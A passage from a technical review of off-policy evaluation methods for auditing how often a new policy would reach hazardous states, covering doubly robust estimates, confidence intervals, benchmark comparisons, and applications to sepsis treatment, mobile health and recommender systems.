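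To see how the errors combine, let e = Q̂ − Q be the error of the fitted Q-function. For the true Q, g(X) equals Q(X) minus the average of γQ(X⁺). Substituting this into the estimate and subtracting the true answer, (1−γ)E_start[Q(X)], leaves

error = (1−γ)E_start[e(X)] − E_logs[ŵ(X){e(X) − γe(X⁺)}].

The true ratio w satisfies the balance identity for every test function, including e. The first term therefore equals E_logs[w(X){e(X) − γe(X⁺)}], and so

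error = E_logs[{w(X) − ŵ(X)}{e(X) − γe(X⁺)}].

Each term is the error in the ratio times a one-step error in Q̂. If either the ratio or Q̂ is exactly right, the only error left is sampling noise. If both errors shrink only as n^(−1/4), their product still shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

Suppose Q̂ is 10% too high everywhere in the three-state machine. Used alone, it gives a hazard share of 9.6%, compared with the true 8.7%. If the fitted weights alone give 7.7%, which is 1 point too low, the combined estimate is 8.8%, because its error is only 10% of theirs, or 0.1 points. The action-only weights alone give an estimate 8 points too low, so the combined estimate is off by 0.8 points, at 9.5%, which is barely better than Q̂ alone.

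Combining the two functions helps only if they have different errors. If both are linear in the same features and each solves its equations exactly, the correction term is zero on the fitting data. With features that don't distinguish the normal state from the degraded one, all three estimates would be 2.9%. The auditor should therefore use different features for the two functions where possible, and compute the estimate on runs that weren't used to fit either function.

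### Confidence intervals

The doubly robust estimate leads to a simple interval. When both fits are accurate enough for the product of their errors to be negligible, the estimate behaves like an average of the weighted one-step differences

ψ = w(X){g(X) + γQ(X⁺) − Q(X)}.

Here Q(X⁺) is averaged over the target policy's actions, and the distribution of starting states is known. The standard error is the standard deviation of ψ divided by √n, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval. With 1,000 independent records from the three-state machine, the standard error is 2.0 points, so an estimate of 8.7% would have an interval from 4.8% to 12.6%. About 95% of the variance comes from fast actions in the degraded state, which make up only about 16 of the records. If the sample happens to contain few of them, the interval may be too narrow.

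The effect is easy to calculate for a simpler interval, which weights the hazard records by their known ratio of 11.8 and uses the usual formula for a proportion. With 1,000 records, this nominal 95% interval contains the true share 93% of the time. It lies entirely below the true share 6.3% of the time and entirely above it 0.9%. With 100 records, it contains the true share only 52% of the time, because 48% of such logs have no hazard records and produce a zero-width interval at 0%. Most of these misses would understate the risk in a safety audit.

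*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) constructs a confidence interval for the new policy's average reward without estimating a variance. It considers every way of weighting the logged records whose divergence from equal weights is within a limit. Solving the Lagrangian problem behind the DICE estimators with each set of weights gives an average reward. The lowest and highest of these averages are the ends of the interval, and finding them takes two optimisations. The limit on divergence is a quantile of a chi-squared distribution (3.84 for a 95% interval) divided by the number of records.

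The interval's coverage approaches its nominal level as the log grows, if the records are independent, the Lagrangian problem has a unique solution and the critic's features can represent Q. Dai and colleagues also proved a finite-sample version, but they found it conservative and used the large-sample version in their tests.

For each setting, the CoinDICE paper sampled 200 datasets and counted how many intervals contained the true value. Coverage was close to nominal in a one-step problem with two actions. In a grid game and the taxi simulation, CoinDICE had more accurate coverage and narrower intervals than a t-test, a Bernstein bound and a bootstrap. All three alternatives used trajectory weights, in runs of 100 or 500 steps, so the comparison does not show that CoinDICE is better than a bootstrap of a DICE estimator.

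Coverage was worse on the Reacher arm, which Dai and colleagues attribute to incomplete optimisation. They also measured coverage there against the median of many networks fitted to the logged data instead of the true value, so an interval could count as correct even if all the networks had the same bias.

To bootstrap an interval, the auditor draws runs from the log with replacement, refits the ratio and repeats the estimate, usually several hundred times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Refitting captures the instability of training, which the variance formula leaves out, but it takes a lot of computation, as Dai and colleagues point out. Resampling whole runs preserves the correlation within them. The method needs many runs, because a few long ones leave little to resample.

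All three intervals measure chance variation in the log and leave out most of the bias. If the features merge the normal and degraded states, more data would shrink each interval around 2.9% until it excluded the true 8.7%. An unrecorded cause of the logged actions has the same effect, and none of the intervals can account for hazards that never appear in the log. An auditor should report separate bounds for confounding and missing coverage instead of widening the interval by an arbitrary amount.

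### What the audit report should contain

Another analyst should be able to repeat the estimate from the report and see which assumptions it depends on. The report should include:

- the question, with the exact definition of g, the discount factor or horizon, the starting states and the date on which the auditor fixed them;
- the target policy's version, the source and period of the logs, and what the operators knew that the logs omit;
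- the state variables, and the numbers of runs and records before and after any exclusions;
- every estimator and setting tried, including those that failed, and the rule for choosing among them;
- the results of each check, with standard errors for the balance tests and a list of the largest weights;
- the effective sample size and the number of records and runs behind each answer;
- the estimates from at least two unlike methods, before and after any clipping or calibration;
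- an interval, with its method and assumptions, and separate bounds for confounding and for target-policy time that the logs do not cover.

The estimate should be reported with the corresponding figure for the behaviour policy. In the example, an operator learns more from reading that hazard time would rise from 0.74% to 8.7% than from seeing 8.7% alone. With both figures, the operator can also make a later comparison with what happens if the new policy goes into use.

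Some findings should lead the auditor to withhold a point estimate:

- The target policy would soon reach pairs that the logs lack, and outside knowledge does not limit what follows.
- The hazard estimate depends on so few runs that removing one would reverse the decision.
- A balance test for the hazard, or for a state leading to it, fails by several standard errors and refitting does not correct it.
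- The balance tests are so noisy that they could not detect an error large enough to change the decision.
- Unlike estimators, or equally defensible settings of one estimator, fall on opposite sides of the operator's limit for acceptable risk.
- Unrecorded information influenced the logged actions, and nobody can defend a limit on its effect.

The auditor can then report the bounds that remain and the records that would narrow them. Operators never run the degraded machine fast, so the most useful new data would come from a supervised trial at high speed.

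## How accurate the estimates have been

Researchers usually measure accuracy in a simulator. They log data under one policy, use the log to estimate how a second policy would do, and then run the second policy to check the estimate. Most tests score only the predicted reward, although an occupancy audit depends on the predicted visits.

Up to 2021, occupancy-ratio estimators often did worse than FQE and similar methods, especially on tasks with many state variables or image inputs. AVG-DICE and FORE did better in their developers' tests, but those tests also showed weaknesses in both.

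### Comparisons from 2019 to 2021

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) ran 33 estimators on eight simulated tasks, ranging from small graphs with runs of a few steps to Enduro, an Atari racing game with runs of 1,000 steps. They repeated each experiment ten times and took the true value from 10,000 runs of the target policy. They counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best one.

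| Estimator | How often it was near the top |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | 30.0% |
| FQE | 23.7% |
| State-ratio estimator of Liu and colleagues | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | 17.3% |
| Q(λ), a version of FQE that looks several steps ahead | 15.0% |
| Best form of trajectory weighting | 4.7% |

MAGIC corrects the fitted values with trajectory weights in the first part of a run and uses the fitted values alone after that. It blends the results from several switching points.

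No method was consistently the most accurate. The ratio estimator ranked near the top almost as often as FQE, and it did well over long horizons in problems with few states. It could do worse when the states were images, because a good measure of similarity between images is hard to choose. The study did not include DualDICE or minimax weight learning, which were new at the time.

The results also depended heavily on the task. When the log omitted part of the state, methods that combined fitted values with trajectory weights clearly outperformed fitted values alone. On Enduro, neither FQE nor the ratio estimator convincingly beat the plain average of the logged rewards. Learned simulators did poorly on complex tasks, but a later autoregressive simulator by Zhang, Paine and colleagues ranked policies better than FQE overall. A method's poor score may therefore be due to the version tested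 rather than the general approach.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested SR-DICE against DualDICE, GradientDICE and temporal-difference learning, which uses the same labels as FQE but adjusts Q a little after each small batch of records. The tests on simulated robots had an easy and a hard setting. In the easy one, the log held 500,000 transitions and the behaviour policy was slightly noisier than the target policy. In the hard one, the log held 50,000 transitions, the noise was larger and a fifth of the actions were random.

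Temporal-difference learning was the most accurate method on every robot in the hard setting. SR-DICE was more accurate than the other two ratio estimators in both settings, except on a humanoid task in the easy setting, where GradientDICE matched it. In the easy setting, the uncorrected average of the logged rewards was often more accurate than every method.

The gap was wider on Atari games, where the state is an image. With a million logged steps per game, DualDICE and GradientDICE diverged, and their errors often grew by many orders of magnitude. SR-DICE and temporal-difference learning gave stable but biased estimates. On most games, the uncorrected average again had the lowest error.

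Fujimoto and colleagues also ran a test on a simulated running robot, using the same policy as both the behaviour policy and the target policy. The only mismatch left was that discounting gives early steps more weight than they have in the log. DualDICE and GradientDICE still did poorly, so their errors cannot all come from differences between policies. An auditor can run the same check on any log before trusting a fitted ratio.

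Fujimoto and colleagues cite the 2021 Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark by Fu, Norouzi and colleagues as further evidence that ratio estimators scale poorly to high-dimensional tasks. They also cite a study by Voloshin and colleagues, but it only partly supports this claim because the one learned ratio estimator in the study was among the better methods overall.

### AVG-DICE and the discount factor

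Che and colleagues compared AVG-DICE with several older methods on simulated robots and classic control tasks such as Cartpole. The older methods included SR-DICE, temporal-difference learning, Hallak and Mannor's COP-TD, and BestDICE, the form of the regularised Lagrangian that Yang and colleagues recommend. In the main test, each log contained 4,000 transitions in runs of 100 steps, and the discount factor was 0.95.

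Most of the older ratio estimators were less accurate than temporal-difference learning, and only SR-DICE was comparable to it. BestDICE was one of the less accurate ones, although its combination of penalties and constraints had performed best on the three small tasks used by Yang and colleagues.

AVG-DICE had the lowest error on most tasks and was close to the best method on Cartpole and Hopper. It also reached a stable estimate fastest. But when Che and colleagues changed the discount factor without retuning, AVG-DICE lost its lead. On a walking robot, it became less accurate than both temporal-difference learning and SR-DICE.

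Accuracy also fell on three of the robots when runs were 200 steps long instead of 100. Che and colleagues suggest this may be because the discounted labels become tiny late in a long run and because a log of 4,000 transitions contains only 20 runs of 200 steps, compared with 40 runs of 100.

The main comparison gave AVG-DICE an advantage because Che and colleagues used the true answers to tune it for those exact conditions, but mostly ran the competing ratio estimators with published settings. The results with a changed discount factor therefore better indicate how accurate AVG-DICE would be in an audit.

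### FORE's linear-Gaussian test

van der Laan and Kallus also ran FORE on samples from their Gaussian example, for which they could calculate both the true reward and the true ratio. In the logs, the state and the action are independent. The target policy chooses an action of about −0.8 times the state, which keeps the state closer to zero. The variance of the state is 1.5 in the logs and 0.51 under the target policy. The chi-squared mismatch Ψ is about 2.7, well below the three-state machine's 7.3, so the logs cover the target policy fairly well.

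The ratio class and the value class each had three adjustable parameters and contained the true function. The table shows the root-mean-square error in total discounted reward, whose true value is 1.30, with 10,000 records over 300 repetitions.

| Method | Function it fits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q-learning | Q | 0.025 |
| FQE reweighted by FORE | Q, after fitting the ratio | 0.052 |
| Minimax weight learning | Ratio | 0.319 |
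| FORE | Ratio | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | Ratio | 0.543 |
| Plain FQE | Q | 41,800 |

Minimax Q-learning, the companion method to minimax weight learning, fits Q and uses a critic to detect violations of the equation Q must satisfy.

Plain FQE failed on this problem because its error grew in every round. Reweighting by FORE's ratio fixed this and reduced the error to 4% of the true value, but using the same ratio directly to average the rewards gave an error of 33%.

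FORE had the smallest error in the ratio at every sample size from 500 to 10,000, but minimax weight learning predicted the reward better. The likely reason is that the error in the average reward is the violation of the balance equation for one test function, Q. Minimax weight learning directly reduces such violations over its critic class, which could probably approximate Q well in this test. FORE instead fits the whole distribution of visits, and its remaining errors can still affect the estimate of this particular reward.

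The test also exaggerates how badly ratio estimators handle long horizons. With 5,000 records, their errors grew roughly in proportion to the effective horizon as it rose from 2 steps to 1,000. But van der Laan and Kallus changed the reward with the discount factor so that the true total stayed at 1.30. At γ = 0.99, the average reward per step is only 0.013, while individual rewards are still large and vary in sign. A ratio estimator has to estimate this small average and then divide it by 1−γ, which multiplies its error by 100, but an auditor who reports a share of time does not make that division.

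The ranking is less consistent in the tests of isotonic Bellman calibration, where FORE had the lowest error of the four estimators before calibration and the highest after it. All of these tests come from FORE's inventors, so an independent comparison on shared tasks would be more informative.

### Correct rewards from wrong visits

An estimate can score well on reward even when its predicted visits are far off. Suppose a benchmark gives the three-state machine a reward of 1 for each fast action outside hazard and no penalty for hazard. Weights that correct only for the actions predict an average reward of 0.79, when the true value is 0.73. Dividing the squared error by the square of the true value, as Voloshin and colleagues do, gives an error of only 0.008. Yet the same weights predict that the machine spends 0.74% of its time in hazard, when the true share is 8.7%.

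This mistake shows up when the reward depends strongly on the hazard. With the penalty of 10 for each step spent in the hazard, the same weights predict +0.72 instead of −0.14. But errors can still cancel. An estimate that halved the hazard share and put fast work at 30% of the time instead of 73% would give exactly the right average reward.

On the walker tasks of Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, the flow model cut the root-mean-square error in total reward by about 89%, but cut the error in predicted states by only half.

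AVG-DICE's published formula leaves out the current action ratio, yet the method had the lowest error on most tasks. In those tests, the two policies probably earned similar rewards in any given state, so the omission had little effect on the error. This is indirect evidence that reward scores can be insensitive to such omissions.

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that SR-DICE's ratios must be reasonably good because its reward estimates match those of a successful value-learning method. The match is weak evidence because it follows from algebra whether or not the ratios are accurate.

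Their direct tests of the ratio are more useful. In one, they drew 1,000 reward functions from randomly initialised neural networks and used the same fitted ratio to estimate the policy's average reward under each. SR-DICE was more accurate than DualDICE and GradientDICE for over 80% of the functions, and for over 98% on the humanoid. Using many rewards checks the balance equation with many test functions instead of one. But random rewards rarely single out a small hazardous region, so a method can do well on average and still misjudge how much time the policy spends there.

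In another test, Fujimoto and colleagues compared fitted ratios with the exact answer on a line of five states. SR-DICE finished with the lowest error for two of the three ways of describing the states. DualDICE overtook it on the third, which used only three features. The problem is easy in one respect, because the true ratio is close to 1 everywhere. The target policy moves left or right at random, so it spends nearly equal time in all five states, and the log contains every state-action pair equally often. The test therefore gives little evidence about how accurately the methods estimate large ratios.

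Even when error in the ratio is measured directly, it can be small for an estimator that misses a rare hazard. If an estimator got every weight in the three-state machine right except those of the hazard records, which it set to zero, the average absolute error in the ratio would be only 0.087. Coverage-stopped FORE's median error with 2,000 records was 0.078 in its own test. That error is small for most purposes, but an estimator with an error that size could still miss most of an 8.7% hazard. A benchmark for occupancy audits would need to report the error for specific regions, including rare ones.

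### How closely the test data resemble real logs

In many tests, the behaviour policy is a noisy copy of the target policy, so the mismatch between them is small. The table gives this mismatch as the second moment of the one-step action ratio, which is 1 when the policies are identical.

| Test | Behaviour policy | Second moment |
|---|---|---|
| SR-DICE, robots, easy setting | Target policy with a third more noise | 1.11 per action variable |
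| SR-DICE, Atari | Target policy with 10% random choices | At most 1.11 |
| AVG-DICE, discrete actions | 70% target policy, 30% random | At most 1.43 |
| AVG-DICE, continuous actions | Target policy with twice the variance | 1.15 per action variable |
| Three-state machine | Fast 20% of the time instead of 80% | 3.25 |

The figures for independent action variables multiply, so with six joints the value is about 1.9 in the easy SR-DICE setting and 2.4 in the AVG-DICE tests. Small differences at each step can also build up into large differences in visits. Still, these tests mostly cover cases where the new policy is a slightly less random version of the system that produced the log.

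This helps explain why the uncorrected average of the logged rewards did so well. If two policies behave almost identically, that average is already close to the right answer, and a correction can easily add more error than it removes. But the average can't help an auditor who wants to know what will change, because it always predicts no change.

Accuracy on near-copies of the logging policy is also a poor guide to accuracy on policies that differ more from it. Voloshin and colleagues started with short runs and similar policies, then increased the mismatch. They measured mismatch as the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, raised to the power of the run length. Lengthening the runs made the estimates about ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in mismatch from making the policies less alike made them about a hundred times less accurate.

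Fujimoto and colleagues repeated their Atari test with a behaviour policy trained by a different algorithm. DualDICE and GradientDICE again did very poorly. On one game, Asterix, a method that learned future features beat the uncorrected average, which suggests that corrections become more useful as the policies diverge. This evidence comes from only one game, though, and the behaviour policy still played it competently.

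The logs are also cleaner than most operational records. In nearly all of these tests, the recorded state is complete and the experimenters know how the behaviour policy chose its actions. The added noise ensures that the log contains actions close to those of the target policy. Operational logs may lack such actions. The linear-Gaussian test draws every record independently, so its data have none of the correlation found within real runs.

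Voloshin and colleagues say that research had neglected practical problems such as missing coverage and unrecorded causes of human decisions. Their own test with an incomplete state is one of the few that come close to these conditions, and the methods ranked differently in it. The most relevant test for a particular audit would use logs from the same system under two existing policies that differ about as much as the old and proposed policies do.

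## Healthcare

A treatment policy changes patients' condition. For example, starting blood-pressure drugs earlier will change patients' blood pressure and fluid levels some hours later, and these affect which treatment they need next. Clinicians considering such a policy would want to know how much time patients would spend with dangerously low blood pressure or on high doses of a drug, as well as how many would survive.

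Researchers can't always start by testing a new treatment policy in a trial. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that researchers do not want to experiment on patients without evidence that a new strategy may improve on current practice. Also, a trial can compare only a few policies, while an algorithm can propose hundreds. Hospitals already hold years of treatment records, so researchers have tried to use those first.

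### Sepsis treatment from intensive-care records

The main test case has been sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a dosing policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital.

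Komorowski and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour intervals and described each interval with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm assigned every interval to one of 750 states. Each action combined one of five dose levels of fluids with one of five of vasopressors, giving 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each was no drug. The only reward came at the end of a stay and was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They counted the transitions between states in 80% of the records and computed the policy with the highest expected reward, allowing only treatments that clinicians had used fairly often.

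Even this large database is sparse at that level of detail. The training records contain roughly 197,000 intervals for 18,750 state-action pairs, or about ten per pair, and each pair can lead to hundreds of next states.

Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the new policy with normalised trajectory weights, although the transition counts could have given a predicted occupancy for every state under it. A policy that always picks one treatment in each state gives zero weight to any patient whose doctors ever chose another. They therefore evaluated a softened version, which takes the recommended treatment 99% of the time and splits the other 1% among the remaining 24. A single disagreement still makes a stay nearly 2,400 times less likely under the softened policy.

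On a second database, covering 128 American hospitals, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the clinicians and 84.5 for the new policy. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion from value to mortality m for stays of T intervals:

value ≈ γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m).

Komorowski and colleagues used a γ of 0.99. With that γ and stays of 13 intervals, the clinicians' value corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16% in the records, and the new policy's value to about 2%. Changing the doses of two treatments is unlikely to prevent nearly nine in ten deaths, so the estimate of the new policy's value is probably much too high.

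Komorowski and colleagues also report that patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the new policy. The 30% figure comes from applying the new policy's recommendations to the states that patients reached under the clinicians' treatment. It is not a predicted occupancy, because it doesn't account for how the new policy would change the states that patients reach.

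### How few patients support the estimate

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had demonstrated the main difficulty a few months earlier. They used a similar design, with 750 states and 25 actions, and tested policies on 3,855 sepsis patients. For a learned policy that picks a single treatment in each state, an average of only 25 patients had a non-zero weight. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that chose the clinicians' most common treatment in each state, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight, and their average stay was six intervals.

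If doctors choose the policy's recommended treatment 30% of the time, about one in 120 stays of four intervals will match the policy throughout, but only about one in six million stays of 13 intervals will.

Gottesman and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 50 random splits of the data. Without normalised weights, the estimates were often many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Normalising the weights gave more realistic values, but they varied too much to rank the policies with confidence. One normalised estimator gave the highest score to a policy of never treating anyone. Only patients who received neither treatment counted towards that score, and they were less ill to begin with.

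Estimating the value from transition counts did not solve the problem. With the test's γ of 0.95, a policy that saved every patient would score about 51 for stays of average length, but the learned policy's estimated value was about 70. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm chose an option for which it had almost no data.

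An occupancy ratio would use much more of the log, because it requires a match in only one interval at a time. But it depends more on the state description, which was unstable here. When Gottesman and colleagues reran the clustering with 100 states and different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

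Gottesman and colleagues also tested a popular informal check on a policy, which is to see whether mortality is lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues had found this pattern for their policy, but the same pattern appeared for a policy that picks treatments at random and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose is often just a sign of severe illness.

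Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that historical records are most reliable for refining existing practice. They also advise readers to ask whether the algorithm had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients effectively supported the estimate, and whether the policy would behave as intended in use.

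### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in most of the 500 models Komorowski and colleagues built, giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' treatment. They argued that weighting trajectories largely excludes difficult cases in which the policy departs from what doctors did, while the clinicians' score includes every death.

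Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explains their own policy's score, because their policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This shows that the policy is not effectively a no-treatment policy, but not that the patients with the largest weights resemble the rest. Checking that would require the distribution of the weights.

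The reply also reports that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and less often in the other 237. A state has about 260 training records on average, so 5% is about 13 records.

Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the method on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient for whom their version recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that the reproduction was a different model, trained on a different group of patients, and that one patient is weak evidence.

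The criticism of the four-hour intervals matters more for an occupancy audit. Doctors usually try to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above. A patient who spends one hour at 50 and three at 75 averages about 69, so the interval is not recorded as low. Even an accurate estimate from such data would miss that hour. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that four hours is coarse and called it an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to follow rapid changes.

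Jeter and colleagues also said that the original paper gave no evidence that the transition counts fitted the data. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average stay was 14.51 intervals, compared with 14.42.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A simulation built from a log's transition counts will reproduce the log's death rate and average stay even if the states are badly chosen, provided it uses the same starting states and action frequencies. The three-state machine with normal and degraded merged would pass the same test, even though its hazard estimate for the new policy is far too low.

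The spread in lengths of stay suggests that the model fits poorly. The reported standard deviation of 0.23 intervals appears to describe averages over batches of 2,500 simulated patients, which implies a standard deviation of about 11.5 intervals for individual patients, compared with 3.75 in the records. A likely reason is that the model does not track time since admission, so some simulated patients stay in intensive care far longer than any patient in the records.

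Both the original evaluation and the reply are retrospective. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the system was far from ready to recommend doses directly and needed prospective testing before clinical use.

### More recent clinical studies

Recent clinical studies mostly still use trajectory weights, FQE and learned simulators. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) applies normalised trajectory weights to four sepsis policies, including ones that always give high or low doses. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) includes the same kind of weights among its three measures. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which concerns low blood pressure during surgery, transforms the cumulative weights to limit their range in long cases. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients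 With Traumatic Brain Injury* combines action ratios with an approximate model in a doubly robust estimate.

*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses FQE to compare the learned policy with clinicians' treatment on a second hospital database. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) removes 20% to 80% of the rewards from the records of 13,943 sepsis patients, then compares its estimates with those from FQE on the complete rewards. This tests how well the method handles missing data, but the FQE reference is itself an estimate. Wang and colleagues' correction for sepsis records cut short by death also applies to a fitted Q, not to an occupancy ratio.

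*Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluates sepsis policies in a simulator trained on patient records. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* also learns a transition table, and compares estimated mortality under the clinicians' policy with true mortality in held-out records. This is a better test than reproducing the original log, but it still evaluates predictions for the clinicians' policy rather than a new one.

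*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, a study of sedation, reports the results closest to an occupancy audit. It estimates that mean arterial pressure would be below 65 for 14.2% of the time under the proposed policy, compared with 18.4% under a policy that imitates clinicians. An unconstrained policy had a slightly lower figure, 13.8%, but 8.1% of its actions were unsafe. An auditor would therefore need to report unsafe actions as well as time with low pressure. The study's four value estimates agree closely, which it treats as a sign of stability, but all four use the same records.

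These evaluations use existing records and simulations, so they do not show whether patients treated under the new policies would spend the predicted time in each state.

Some researchers have tested how doctors respond to AI treatment advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* presented prescribers with 24 patient scenarios and suggestions from the AI Clinician. It measured their prescriptions, not patient outcomes. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares how often physicians chose the treatment that experts rated best with how often they would have chosen it if they had always followed the advice. It estimates the policy's value separately, from held-out patient records.

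If doctors can reject an algorithm's recommendations, patients' treatment depends on how the doctors respond to them. An auditor knows the algorithm's action probabilities but has to estimate the doctors'. An occupancy prediction that assumes doctors always follow the recommendations is for a different policy from the one used to treat patients.

### Mobile health and the HeartSteps study

In mobile health, an app makes many small, low-risk decisions, such as whether to send a reminder. Researchers can randomise each decision and record its probability, a design known as a micro-randomised trial. Randomisation prevents unrecorded information from influencing the logged actions and ensures that each action sometimes occurs.

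*Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (Liao, Klasnja and Murphy, 2019) analysed HeartSteps, a 42-day trial in which an app could suggest physical activity to sedentary adults five times a day. Each time, it sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 unless the person was unavailable, for example because they were driving or already walking. The analysis covered 37 of the 44 participants. The reward was the log of the step count over the next 30 minutes, and the state included recent steps, location, temperature and the number of notifications in the past week.

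Liao and colleagues wanted to predict results for a planned year-long study with about 2,000 decisions per person. They chose a long-run average because even a discount factor of 0.99 gives the 200th decision, 40 days into the study, a weight of only 0.13. Trajectory weights would be useless over a full year.

Liao and colleagues based their point estimate on a relative value function, Q. It gives the expected total difference between future rewards and the long-run average reward η, starting from a given state and action. In the notation used earlier, the correct Q and η satisfy

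E[R + Q(X⁺) | X] = η + Q(X).

The method fits Q and η with two nested regressions. For each candidate pair, the inner regression predicts the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation from the current state and action. The outer regression picks the pair that minimizes the average squared prediction plus a complexity penalty. The inner regression averages over next states before the squaring, which avoids double-sampling bias.

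They estimate the occupancy ratio w in the same way. For any function q, define

u(X) = 1 − q(X) + E[q(X⁺) | X].

For long-run averages, the balance identity makes the two terms in q cancel when the logs are weighted by w. Every choice of q therefore gives E_logs[w(X)u(X)] = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

1 ≤ E_logs[w(X)²] × E_logs[u(X)²],

and the two sides are equal only when u is proportional to w. The q that minimises the average of u² therefore gives the ratio up to a constant, and dividing u by its average over the logs gives w itself. An inner regression estimates u, doing the job of the critic in a DICE method. With kernel functions, the whole calculation has an exact formula, so no min–max training is needed.

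This study uses the ratio only in the confidence intervals. If the one-step errors have constant variance σ², the variance of the estimated average for n people with T decisions each is approximately σ²Ψ/(nT), where Ψ is the chi-squared mismatch. In simulations with 25 or 40 people, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time.

| Policy | Estimated average reward | Location-based policy minus this one, 95% interval |
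|---|---|---|
| Send suggestions only at home or work | 3.155 | n/a |
| Always send when available | 3.127 | −0.161 to 0.217 |
| Never send | 2.962 | −0.016 to 0.402 |

The location-based policy would increase steps by roughly 22%, or about 55 steps per half hour, compared with never sending suggestions. The interval runs from a 2% decrease to a 49% increase, so the benefit is uncertain. The study does not report predicted state occupancies or compare its predictions with results from the year-long study.

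Liao, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Policy Learning in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, include the same ratio in the point estimate:

η̂ = E_logs[ŵ(X){R + Q̂(X⁺) − Q̂(X)}] / E_logs[ŵ(X)].

Liao, Qi and colleagues used the doubly robust estimate for a long-run average and proved an error bound for the ratio estimator. Their method allows the behaviour policy to depend on a person's whole history, which is useful because many apps adapt to their users. They tested it in simulations and on data from a physical-activity study, using it both to evaluate policies and to choose one.

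Randomising actions does not guarantee good coverage of states. At a sending probability of 0.6, a HeartSteps participant who was always available would receive about 21 suggestions a week. A policy that always sends suggestions would raise this to 35, which would almost never occur in the logs. If people start to ignore the app after months of frequent suggestions, a 42-day study may contain little evidence of this. Liao and colleagues say that unrecorded engagement and burden may cause the transition probabilities to change over time.

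## Recommender systems and online platforms

A recommender's choices change what users want next and how often they return. An estimate that corrects only for the current choice leaves out these later effects.

Suppose each user of a video service is either interested or bored. Interested users click on 50% of sensational recommendations and 30% of ordinary ones. Bored users click on 20% of sensational recommendations and 10% of ordinary ones. Each sensational recommendation makes an interested user bored with probability 5%. A bored user recovers with probability 2% per recommendation, whatever the service shows. The old policy recommends sensational videos 10% of the time, and the new one would recommend them 90% of the time.

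| | Bored users | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, long run | 20% | 27.8% |
| New policy, correcting only the current choice | 20% | 42.2% |
| New policy, long run | 69% | 27.9% |

Under the new policy, the click rate would hardly change, and more than three times as many users would be bored. Weighting the logged clicks by the action ratio wrongly predicts that the click rate would rise by half.

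### The correction that YouTube left out

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) described a well-known system that omits the state correction in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. The system picks candidates for YouTube's recommendations from millions of videos. They trained it on logs from several earlier recommenders with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely when high rewards followed it. Since the logs came from other policies, each record needs a weight:

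ω_t = [d_t(s_t)/b_t(s_t)] × [π(a_t|s_t)/π_b(a_t|s_t)] × Π π(a_k|s_k)/π_b(a_k|s_k), with the product running over the later steps k > t.

The first factor is the state ratio, and the second corrects the current choice. The third corrects the later choices, which matter because the reward for a recommendation includes what the user does over the next 4 to 10 hours.

The full weight can vary enormously, so Chen and colleagues kept only the second factor. They cite a bound on the resulting error, which is at most proportional to the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. The bound guarantees a small error only if the policies are similar. Yet Chen and colleagues reject training methods that keep each new policy close to the last one, because catalogues and user behaviour change too quickly.

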